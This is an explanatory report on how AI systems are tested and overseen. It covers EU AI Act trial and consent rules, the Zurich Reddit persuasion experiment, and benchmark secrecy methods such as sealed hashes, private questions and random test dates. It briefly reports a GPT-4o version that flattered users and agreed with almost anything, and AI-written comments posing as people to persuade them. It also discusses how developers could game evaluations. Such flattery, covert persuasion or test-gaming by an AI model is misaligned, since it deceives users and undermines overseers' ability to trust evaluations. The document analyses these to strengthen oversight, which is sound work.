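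Federal testing is voluntary and gives officials no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The government finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Participating developers can therefore know more about the government's procedure than the public does.

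The White House accord is newer and also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that in early December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, though it remains nonbinding. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The public knows when the auditors should be in place, but the deadline doesn't commit anyone to publishing what they find.

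Britain has not ruled out legislation. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July that AISI already had early access to recent leading models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. A law could give AISI a legal right to that access and require developers to list the tests they had run. eWeek points out that it would also have to define the system being tested, because an agent with internet access and passwords can do things that the same model cannot do on its own.

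## Notice to people on whom AI systems are tried out

The public seldom hears about laboratory tests in advance, but few outsiders have reason to object, because these tests rarely endanger them. In a deployment trial, by contrast, if the housing office's model ranks a gas leak as routine, a tenant is at risk that same day, whatever the city later learns from the mistake. Tenants can refuse that risk only if they know about the trial beforehand.

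The EU AI Act similarly exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. *Recital 141* of the Act says real-world testing needs extra guarantees because of its possible consequences for individuals.

### The steps in Article 60

Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets the conditions for trying out a "high-risk" system on people before it goes on sale or into service. Annex III lists many of the high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. A model that only ranks repair requests may fall outside the list. The Act places most of the duties on the "provider", usually the company that developed the system.

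1. The provider writes a testing plan, which covers the objectives, method, places, people, period and monitoring.
2. It submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
3. It registers the trial in an EU database under a unique number. Under the EU AI Act's *Annex IX*, the entry includes the names of the organisations involved, a brief description of the system and a summary of the plan.
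4. It obtains informed consent from the people taking part.
5. It runs the trial for no longer than necessary, and for six months at most. It can add up to six more by notifying the authority beforehand and explaining why.
6. Qualified staff oversee the trial, and they must be able to reverse or disregard what the system recommends. After a serious incident, the provider must report it and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the trial.
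7. The provider tells the authority the final outcome.

The authority can therefore compare the plan from before the trial with the result from after it. Article 60 does not require the provider to publish either. It also doesn't require the provider to state in the plan what would count as a failure, although the European Commission can specify the plan's contents in more detail.

### Who learns about the trial

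Article 61 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires the provider to explain the trial's nature, objectives, conditions and expected duration, and any inconvenience it may cause, before anyone agrees to take part. The provider must also tell people that they can refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and how to ask for a decision by the system to be reversed or disregarded. The provider must date and document the consent and give each person a copy.

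Under Article 71 of the EU AI Act, only the authorities and the Commission can see a trial's registration entry unless the provider agrees to make it public, so a tenants' association or a journalist may never find out that the trial exists. Participants receive the trial's registration number, but by default they can't look up the entry either.

Trials of systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a secure, non-public section of the database. Trials of systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally. Entries for ordinary trials are also closed to the public unless the provider opens them, so the practical difference is limited.

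Police trials can also go ahead without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but neither the trial nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the tester must delete their personal data afterwards. An arrest based on the system's output would seem to break the ban on negative effects. The exception fits a trial in which officers record what the system recommends but don't act on it.

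Article 60 also requires member states to let their authorities inspect trials without warning, remotely or on site. This is consistent with the law's requirement to notify participants of the trial, because they need that notice to decide whether to take part, while a provider warned of an inspection could complete missing consent forms beforehand.

### What applies in late 2026

Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, and Article 61 took effect the same day. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, had come into force a week earlier. It widened the range of systems that providers can try out but left the consent rules in Article 61 unchanged. Its stated aim was to foster innovation.

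Article 60 originally covered only the uses in Annex III. It now also covers AI in some regulated products, including medical devices, which remain subject to their own laws on testing. A new Article 60a lets each member state allow trials of AI in a further group of products, such as aircraft and machinery, if it first adopts a framework for them. The framework must include a plan agreed with an authority and the same consent rules as Article 60. But Article 60a does not carry over the duty to register the trial, or the condition that staff can reverse the system's decisions, which would be hard to meet once a machine has physically moved.

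The amending law also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the text on EUR-Lex. Until then, the Act appears to require more before a six-month trial of a recruitment tool than before an ordinary launch. A company could avoid the Act's consent rule by selling the tool without a trial, though it would still have to follow data protection and employment law.

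### When knowing about a trial changes the result

People who know they are being studied may behave differently. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after experiments at an American factory in the 1920s, although later analysts found only weak signs of it in the surviving data on factory lighting.

Suppose the housing office's staff, sorting repair reports by hand, wrongly rank 4% of the urgent ones as routine, and the model wrongly ranks 3%. Suppose also that tenants who hear about the trial describe their problems more fully, which lowers either rate by one percentage point.

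| Who hears about the trial | Error rate, staff | Error rate, model | Apparent advantage of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4% | 3% | 1 point |
| Tenants in the model's districts | 4% | 2% | 2 points |
| Tenants in all six districts | 3% | 2% | 1 point |

If the city writes only to tenants in the model's districts, the model's advantage will look twice as large as it is. Writing to everyone corrects the comparison, but both error rates will still be lower than they would be without notice. With notice, the model just meets the city's limit of one misranked urgent report in fifty (2%), but it would exceed that limit without notice.

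Whether 2% is misleading depends on what tenants do after the trial. If the city adopts the model and keeps telling tenants about it, and they keep writing fuller reports, 2% is the better forecast, but 3% is better if they go back to writing "boiler broken" after a month.

### Methods from research on people

Medical researchers and psychologists can inform people without spoiling a study, often by asking for consent but holding back the hypothesis. Volunteers may hear that a study is about reading news articles, but not that it measures whether they notice the author's name. Article 61 leaves less room for this, because the provider must explain the trial's objectives. The city could still say that it is comparing two ways of sorting reports, without listing the errors it will count.

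Researchers can't always ask each person for consent. Patients in cardiac arrest can't give it, so American rules require researchers to consult the community and publicise a trial of a new treatment before it starts. Researchers in some trials have offered bracelets to people who want to be left out. These steps give the community a chance to object, but a patient who missed the publicity doesn't get that chance.

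A third method is to tell everyone about the study and then assign people at random. The city could write to all six districts and draw lots for the two that get the model. But there are only 15 ways to choose two districts from six, so even if those two did best, there would be a 1 in 15 chance (about 7%) of that happening by luck. The city would learn more by randomly assigning each repair report to the model or to staff. Tenants would know about the trial but not which had sorted their own report, so they could not adapt to one method more than the other.

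Researchers who have concealed something can debrief people afterwards by telling them what was hidden and why, and may let them withdraw their data. Debriefing corrects a false belief, but it comes too late for people to refuse to take part. Researchers also need a way to reach them, which is harder when people use pseudonymous accounts on a website.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

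Researchers at the University of Zurich used none of these methods before an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Members award a symbol called a delta to anyone whose reply changes their view. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the team posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025.

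The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that 1,783 comments earned 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. In their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers said they ran the study because they feared malicious actors could use such systems to manipulate public opinion.

The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments, so members had reason to believe they were arguing with people. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of the accounts also claimed personal experience, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and told the members in April 2025. Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had not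 known beforehand either, in a post quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

Ho (2025) reports that a university ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but declined to block publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the university later promised to investigate and to review its assessment process, and that the researchers decided not to publish.

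The researchers argued in their defence that labelling the comments as AI-written would have made the study unfeasible. They also said that they had checked every comment for harm, and that members of this forum ask to hear arguments against their views. The objection to labelling is reasonable, since a label would have changed how people read each comment. But it doesn't explain why the researchers never asked the moderators, who had helped with other studies and said they were happy to work with researchers who approached them first. The moderators might well have refused, but a commenter on the Retraction Watch article argued that expecting a refusal is no excuse for not asking. The commenter suggested asking members in general terms whether they would accept some deceptive posts for the sake of research.

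Members who agreed to that would probably have become more suspicious of every reply. If they had grown equally suspicious of human and AI comments, the researchers could still have compared the two, but would have learned less about the danger that worried them, which was how persuasive undisclosed AI is to people who suspect nothing.

Researchers can also recruit participants. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, ran two preregistered randomised experiments online with representative samples of Americans. In the first, AI chatbots reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted for a month. Walter could measure how long it lasted because the participants had joined a study and could answer questions again later, whereas a delta records only what a member thought of an argument at the time. But people who have signed up for a study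 may pay more attention to a chatbot than they would at home, so Walter's result may not carry over to an ordinary forum.

### A breast-screening trial in Sweden

Researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial tested AI in a public breast-cancer screening service after telling women about the trial in their screening invitations. Women who objected could opt out. The researchers also registered the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov. After a radiographer took each remaining woman's scan, a computer randomly assigned it to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as usual. In the other, an AI system scored each scan for risk, and scans below the highest risk level generally went to one radiologist instead of two. The researchers published detection results for all participants in 2025.

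Nearly 106,000 women took part. Radiologists who used the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The share of women with a false alarm was almost the same (1.5% and 1.4%), and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

Notice did very little to weaken this trial's results. A woman who had read about the study couldn't change what her scan showed, and she didn't know which group she was in. Women who opted out did so before the random assignment, so their leaving could not bias the comparison, though the result is weaker evidence about people like them. The radiologists did know when they were using the AI, and may have read those scans with extra care. An invitation with a way to opt out is weaker than the documented consent that Article 61 requires.

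### Experiments on the users of AI products

Technology companies routinely give different versions of a product to random groups of users and compare how the groups behave, a method called A/B testing. In April 2025 OpenAI tried a new version of GPT-4o on a small group of ChatGPT users, who seemed to like it, and then released it widely. Many users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Users who knew they had an experimental version might have reported the flattery earlier. They might also have looked for faults they would otherwise have ignored, making their ratings less typical.

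Some product experiments aim to change how people feel. Facebook worked with Cornell University on one that altered the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds without telling them, according to a blog post by the headset brand VIVE. The paper, published in 2014, treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent.

The terms of consumer chatbots typically say that the company may use conversations to improve its services and may change features. A careful reader can infer that experiments happen, but not when one is running, what it measures or how to refuse it. Some companies let users keep their conversations out of training data, but this setting doesn't necessarily remove them from experiments.

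Article 60 does not fill this gap. It covers high-risk systems that are not yet on the market, whereas most product experiments involve ordinary chatbots already on sale. The Act also defines real-world testing as gathering data to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements, so a persuasion experiment like the Zurich one would probably fall outside that definition even if an EU university ran it.

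Asking for consent to every experiment would be impractical, and few users would care about a test of two button colours. A company could instead offer one setting that keeps a user out of all experiments, and ask separately before any that might affect someone's mood, health or political views. It could also debrief users more easily than the Zurich researchers, because it usually has its users' email addresses.

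## Sealed plans, private questions and unpredictable dates

People affected by a deployment trial need to hear about it in time to refuse, but they rarely need the test questions or the exact dates of the checks on its results. An evaluator can withhold these details and still let others check its work later. It can seal its plan, keep its questions private, pick the date at random, or publish each part of the test at a different time.

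### How to seal a plan

A sealed commitment relies on a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common method, produces a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

Even if the invented institute decides not to tell the developer that three successes at the cyber range count as a failure, it can set that threshold in advance.

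1. It writes the final plan in a file.
2. It generates a long random string and adds it to the file.
3. It computes the hash of the two together and lodges the hash with an outside register, which records the date.
4. It runs the test.
5. It publishes the plan and the random string.
6. Anyone can compute the hash again. If it matches, the institute has not altered the plan since that date.

Without the random string, a developer that knew the institute's standard template could guess the threshold by filling in each number from one to ten, hashing the ten versions and seeing which one matched. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the technical names for the two properties a commitment needs, which are "hiding" (it leaks nothing about the contents) and "binding" (nobody can open it to show different contents).

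The institute should hash each of its 40 hacking tasks separately, with a different random string for each. It can then reveal the plan after the test but keep the tasks secret for another round. An auditor with permission to see the tasks can confirm that nobody swapped any of them.

Until the institute opens the plan, the public sees only a hash and a date. People have to trust that the register recorded the date correctly and that the institute sealed only one plan.

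### Sealing twenty plans and opening one

An institute that wanted the model to pass could seal two plans for each threshold from one to ten, one that repeats crashed attempts and one that doesn't, for a total of 20. If the model then takes over the range in four attempts, the institute opens a plan with a threshold of five and announces a pass. Anyone who checks the hash will find that it matches.

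The owner of a private benchmark can use the same trick when showing outsiders a random sample of its questions to prove their quality. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) calculate in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* that if ten of 1,000 questions are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 35% chance of including none of them. If the owner secretly draws five such samples, the chance that at least one has no faulty questions rises to 88%.

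Two rules together fix this. The register publishes a count of each evaluator's commitments, and the evaluator must open every one by a fixed date. If an evaluator has registered 20 hashes for one test and opened only one, readers will ask about the other 19. They should count an unopened plan against the evaluator even if the evaluator says it lost the random string, because a dishonest evaluator would say that too.

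In Karamuk and colleagues' proposed system, each audit has a name agreed in advance, and each server accepts only one commitment under that name. An evaluator could still register under other names or ask a friendly organisation to do so. The register therefore needs some means other than hashing to tie every account to a real organisation.

Honest researchers can also end up with several sealed versions. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a program meant to spot growing research topics early. The researchers sealed its predictions so they could be judged years later. In October 2026 they found that none of their first four lists came from exactly the program whose past performance they had reported. They sealed a new prediction from the right program the same day, and disclosed the mismatch and some earlier sealed drafts. Without that disclosure, a reader who checked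 only the hashes would have found nothing wrong.

### Letting chance choose which questions to show

Karamuk and colleagues also want to stop a benchmark's owner from picking its best questions to show. Under their protocol, NoCherry, the owner hashes every question and sends the hashes to several independent servers. A public network produces a new random number every three seconds, and a number produced after that determines which questions the owner must reveal.

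Auditors don't have to trust the owner to choose the sample fairly, but they do have to trust at least one of the servers and assume that any conspiracy among members of the random-number network is too small to control it.

Random sampling usually catches widespread faults but can easily miss rare ones. If the owner reveals each question with a 10% probability, the sample has a better than 99% chance of including at least one of 50 faulty questions. If only one question is faulty, the chance of including it is 10%. The protocol also cannot show that the owner lodged all the questions it uses. So far the team has tested registration only on servers it ran itself.

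### Embargoed registers and deposit with a regulator

An evaluator can also give the whole plan to someone else to keep. In an embargoed registration, a register stores the plan and publishes it on a set date. The Open Science Framework, where many psychologists register their plans, allows embargoes of up to four years. The evaluator can instead deposit the plan with a regulator, which may never publish it.

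| | Sealed commitment | Embargoed registration | Deposit with a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees before the test | A hash and a date | Usually nothing | Whatever the regulator chooses to publish |
| Who can read the plan before the test | Only the evaluator | The register's staff | The regulator |
| Whom the public must trust | The register, for the date and the count | The register, to keep the secret and open the plan on time | The regulator, to compare the plan with the result and speak up |
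| How it can fail | The evaluator never opens the plan | Someone leaks it, or the evaluator lodges several under different names | The regulator leaks it, doesn't read it or stays silent |

An embargoed plan is more likely to be published than a sealed one, because the evaluator doesn't have to do anything when the embargo ends. An embargo suits a study registered for the next model, because the plan has to stay private until the test.

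A regulator who reads the plan before the test can object while there is still time to change it, for example if the institute's threshold is far too high. Neither a hash nor an automatic embargo allows this. Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, authorities receive plans for trials of high-risk systems in advance.

The evaluator can combine the methods by giving the regulator the plan and publishing its hash. If the plan becomes public years later, for example through a court case, anyone can check that it is the one the regulator received.

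### Public design with private questions

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, divides a benchmark into design and content, and recommends publishing the design and keeping the content private. The design covers what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The content covers the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking answers and the method of combining marks into a score.

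*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reaches a similar position with a mathematical model in which publishing a benchmark's questions lowers its validity, while publishing its procedures raises it. These effects are properties of the model and were not measured.

Truong and colleagues compare five tests, which ask users to trust quite different people:

| Test | Public | Hidden | Whom users must trust |
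|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college entrance exam | Test specifications, and studies of how well scores predict college grades | Live questions | The College Board, whose work outside specialists review |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Protocols and detailed results | Test images, often even after the test | A government agency with no product to sell |
| SEAL, run by the data company Scale AI | General method and subject areas | Questions and thresholds | A company that also sells training data to developers |
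| Chatbot Arena | Rating method and voting rules | Visitors' future prompts | The operator, to treat developers equally |
| HELM, from Stanford University | Almost everything | Some medical questions | Developers, not to train on the public questions |

Scale AI has the clearest conflict of interest because it sells training data to companies whose models it tests. If that data resembles its test questions, the client's model has an advantage even if nobody leaked a question. Users cannot check for this because they can see neither the training data nor the questions.

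Questions for evaluating AI also need more protection than exam questions, because a developer can store every question that an evaluator sends to its model, whereas a student forgets most of the SAT. Truong and colleagues therefore argue that the evaluator has to keep replacing the questions, since hiding them once isn't enough.

The proposal goes too far in hiding the marking rules and thresholds along with the questions. An evaluator that keeps its threshold secret can change it after seeing the score, so the evaluator should either publish the threshold or seal it before the test.

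Evaluators have theoretical reasons to keep developers uncertain about how they will weight the parts of a score. In an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, which Truong and colleagues discuss, the person setting the reward announces two possible sets of weights and says that one will be chosen at random. Suppose a safety score combines honesty with refusal of dangerous requests, and the evaluator will weight them either 80 to 20 or 20 to 80. A risk-averse developer will then work on both. The evaluator can publish both sets of weights and the method of random selection, so that only the outcome is uncertain.

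In other models, secrecy backfires. Several developers can pool their scores to work out what a fixed secret test contains, which gives them an advantage over a developer that has nobody to share with. The evaluator may also misjudge what developers believe about the test, and so fail to predict how they will adapt. As in Lazear's model of speeding drivers, whether secrecy is the better policy depends on who is adapting and how hard adapting is for them.

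### Who could see FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows that private questions may not be private from everyone. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, and OpenAI soon reported a record score on it for its new model, o3. It also emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, but for a holdout set of 50 it would see only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems and solutions to anyone else. Epoch had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about it.

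Replying in the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and cited the holdout set as an extra safeguard. But bruce, in *bruce's Shortform*, pointed to a statement that the holdout set did not exist yet. Epoch clarified that it was still finalising the set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the organisation should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start.

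None of these accounts shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer with access to problems can benefit without training on them, for instance by testing several versions of a model on them and releasing the one that does best. Rivals could not do the same, and outsiders had no way to check a verbal promise.

A holdout set allows a partial check, because a model that has gained from seeing the other solutions should do worse on it. But 50 problems are too few to detect a modest advantage. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, its scores on the 50 and on the other 250 would have to differ by roughly 13 percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

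Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Without revealing any problems, an evaluator in this position could publish a list of everyone who has seen the questions or answers, and report separate scores for the problems each developer has and hasn't seen.

### How quickly a private pool wears out

Private questions also become less private each time an evaluator uses them. Suppose an evaluator has 500 questions, draws 20 of them (4%) at random for each round, and then puts them back. Each question has a 96% chance of escaping any one round, so the chance that it has been used at least once after ten rounds is:

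1 − 0.96^10 ≈ 0.34, or 34%

After 17 rounds the chance is 50%. In round 11, about seven of the 20 questions will have appeared before. If a developer has stored all the old questions and trained its model to answer them, a model that would score 60% on new questions will score about 73%. This is the worst case, since a developer may have taken part in only a few rounds or may have kept its promise not to store the questions.

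If the evaluator instead retires each question after one use, no model is tested on an old question. The pool then lasts only 25 rounds, unless the evaluator writes 20 new questions for each round. New questions may also be easier or harder than the old ones, which complicates comparisons between rounds. The evaluator can repeat a few questions to measure the difference, but reusing them exposes them further.

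A sensible rule is to retire a question once it has reached a developer that might store it, or immediately if it leaks. The evaluator should publish the question only after every model being compared has taken the test. Otherwise, the developer whose model is tested last can study it beforehand. Questions about making weapons should stay private even after they are retired.

Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, build such a rule into PeerBench, a prototype testing platform. Contributors register a commitment to each test before using it. When a new test comes in, the platform permanently retires the worst or oldest one from scoring and publishes it with the models' answers.

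The hard choice is when to test each model. It is fairest to test all the models at once on the same secret questions, then discard them, but developers would have to wait for the next session and question writers would have to write a new set each time. PeerBench's prototype mostly tests models as they arrive. It treats the first score as preliminary, because the developer may have seen some of the questions when an earlier model was tested on them. The score becomes more reliable as new questions replace the old.

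### Dates drawn at random

An evaluator can announce a testing period without revealing the exact date. This helps little before a model's release, because the developer already knows the date. It can help with a model already on sale. If the developer knew which week the test would happen, it might add extra safeguards for that week only. If the test could happen in any of 13 weeks, the developer has to keep the safeguards on for all 13, and its users benefit throughout.

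The public may suspect that the evaluator picked a convenient date or tipped off the developer. Random selection can address the first suspicion. Before the period starts, the evaluator seals a secret random number. A public source, such as the network that NoCherry uses, then produces a second number, and a published formula turns the two into a date. Outsiders cannot work out the date because they know only the second number. The evaluator cannot steer the result because it sealed its own number first. After the test, the evaluator reveals its number so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The evaluator could still tell the developer the date in private, and repeating the calculation would not detect this.

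With one test per period, the developer can also relax as soon as the test is over. The evaluator could instead hold a separate draw each week, with a 1 in 13 chance of a test, so that a test one week doesn't make a test the next week less likely. But there would then be a 35% chance of no test at all in 13 weeks. One guaranteed test plus a small weekly chance of another avoids both problems, but means running more tests.

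The city can tell tenants that the housing trial will last three months and still choose at random the days whose repair reports surveyors will check, without telling its staff which days those are. Staff could take extra care on one known day, but they would find it hard to keep that up for three months.

### Releasing a test in stages

Mathematicians have tried two versions of staged release on AI models. In one, *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten research questions they had already solved, and posted encrypted answers. They did this in February 2026 and released the answers on 13 February, a date they had announced in advance. Anyone could attempt the questions in the meantime, but the organisers could not verify how much human help a model had received.

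For the next round, the organisers kept the questions private and ran the tests themselves. They announced the round on 14 March, tested four AI systems around the end of May and published the results on 10 June (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They released the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the logs. The systems had to call commercial models over the internet, so the problems reached the developers' computers during the test. That mattered little because the organisers were about to publish the problems anyway.

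In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose a stricter contest in which even the types of task stay secret until scoring begins. The organisers publish the rules, the scoring method and a hash of the encrypted tasks, and developers commit to a fixed version of their model before the test. The organisers release the scores after the test, and the tasks and code later. If they find a bug, they must disclose it and rerun every model. Nobody has yet run the contest. Cruz and Aji concede that a company running its own model could quietly change it after committing to a version, so they would label those results as less certain.

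The institute could adapt the idea to a model that the public doesn't know about yet:

| Stage | The institute publishes | It still withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Between model releases | Its general method, for outside comment | Which model it will test next |
| Just before the test | The hash of the plan, added to a public count | The model's name, the threshold and the tasks |
| On release day | The plan, the random string and the result | The tasks |
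| After the tasks retire | The tasks, answers and logs, where safe | Dangerous material |

The institute also needs a deadline for opening the plan in case the developer cancels the release. Otherwise the tests of the most dangerous models might never be made public.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. In June, Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, fixing 135 and removing 12. Until then, people had been comparing models partly on faulty problems.

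Public benchmarks contain errors too, but anyone can look for them. Cruz and Aji describe how researchers cleaned up GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original version, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one.

Keeping the questions secret also makes a result harder to replicate. Other researchers can write new questions from the same published design, but if they get a different score, they cannot tell whether the first evaluator made a mistake or the questions differed in difficulty. They can find out once the evaluator retires and publishes the original questions, but by then the developer may have withdrawn the model.

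The evaluator also gains power because it decides which questions count, which models to test and when to publish. Cheng and colleagues would give those decisions to a board with rotating members from several institutions, and would publish statistics on the topics and difficulty of each secret test. Cruz and Aji would assign different people to choose the tasks, run the test and write the report. A developer that suspects a question is faulty could then complain to someone other than the test's author. But each additional person who sees the private questions increases the risk of a leak.
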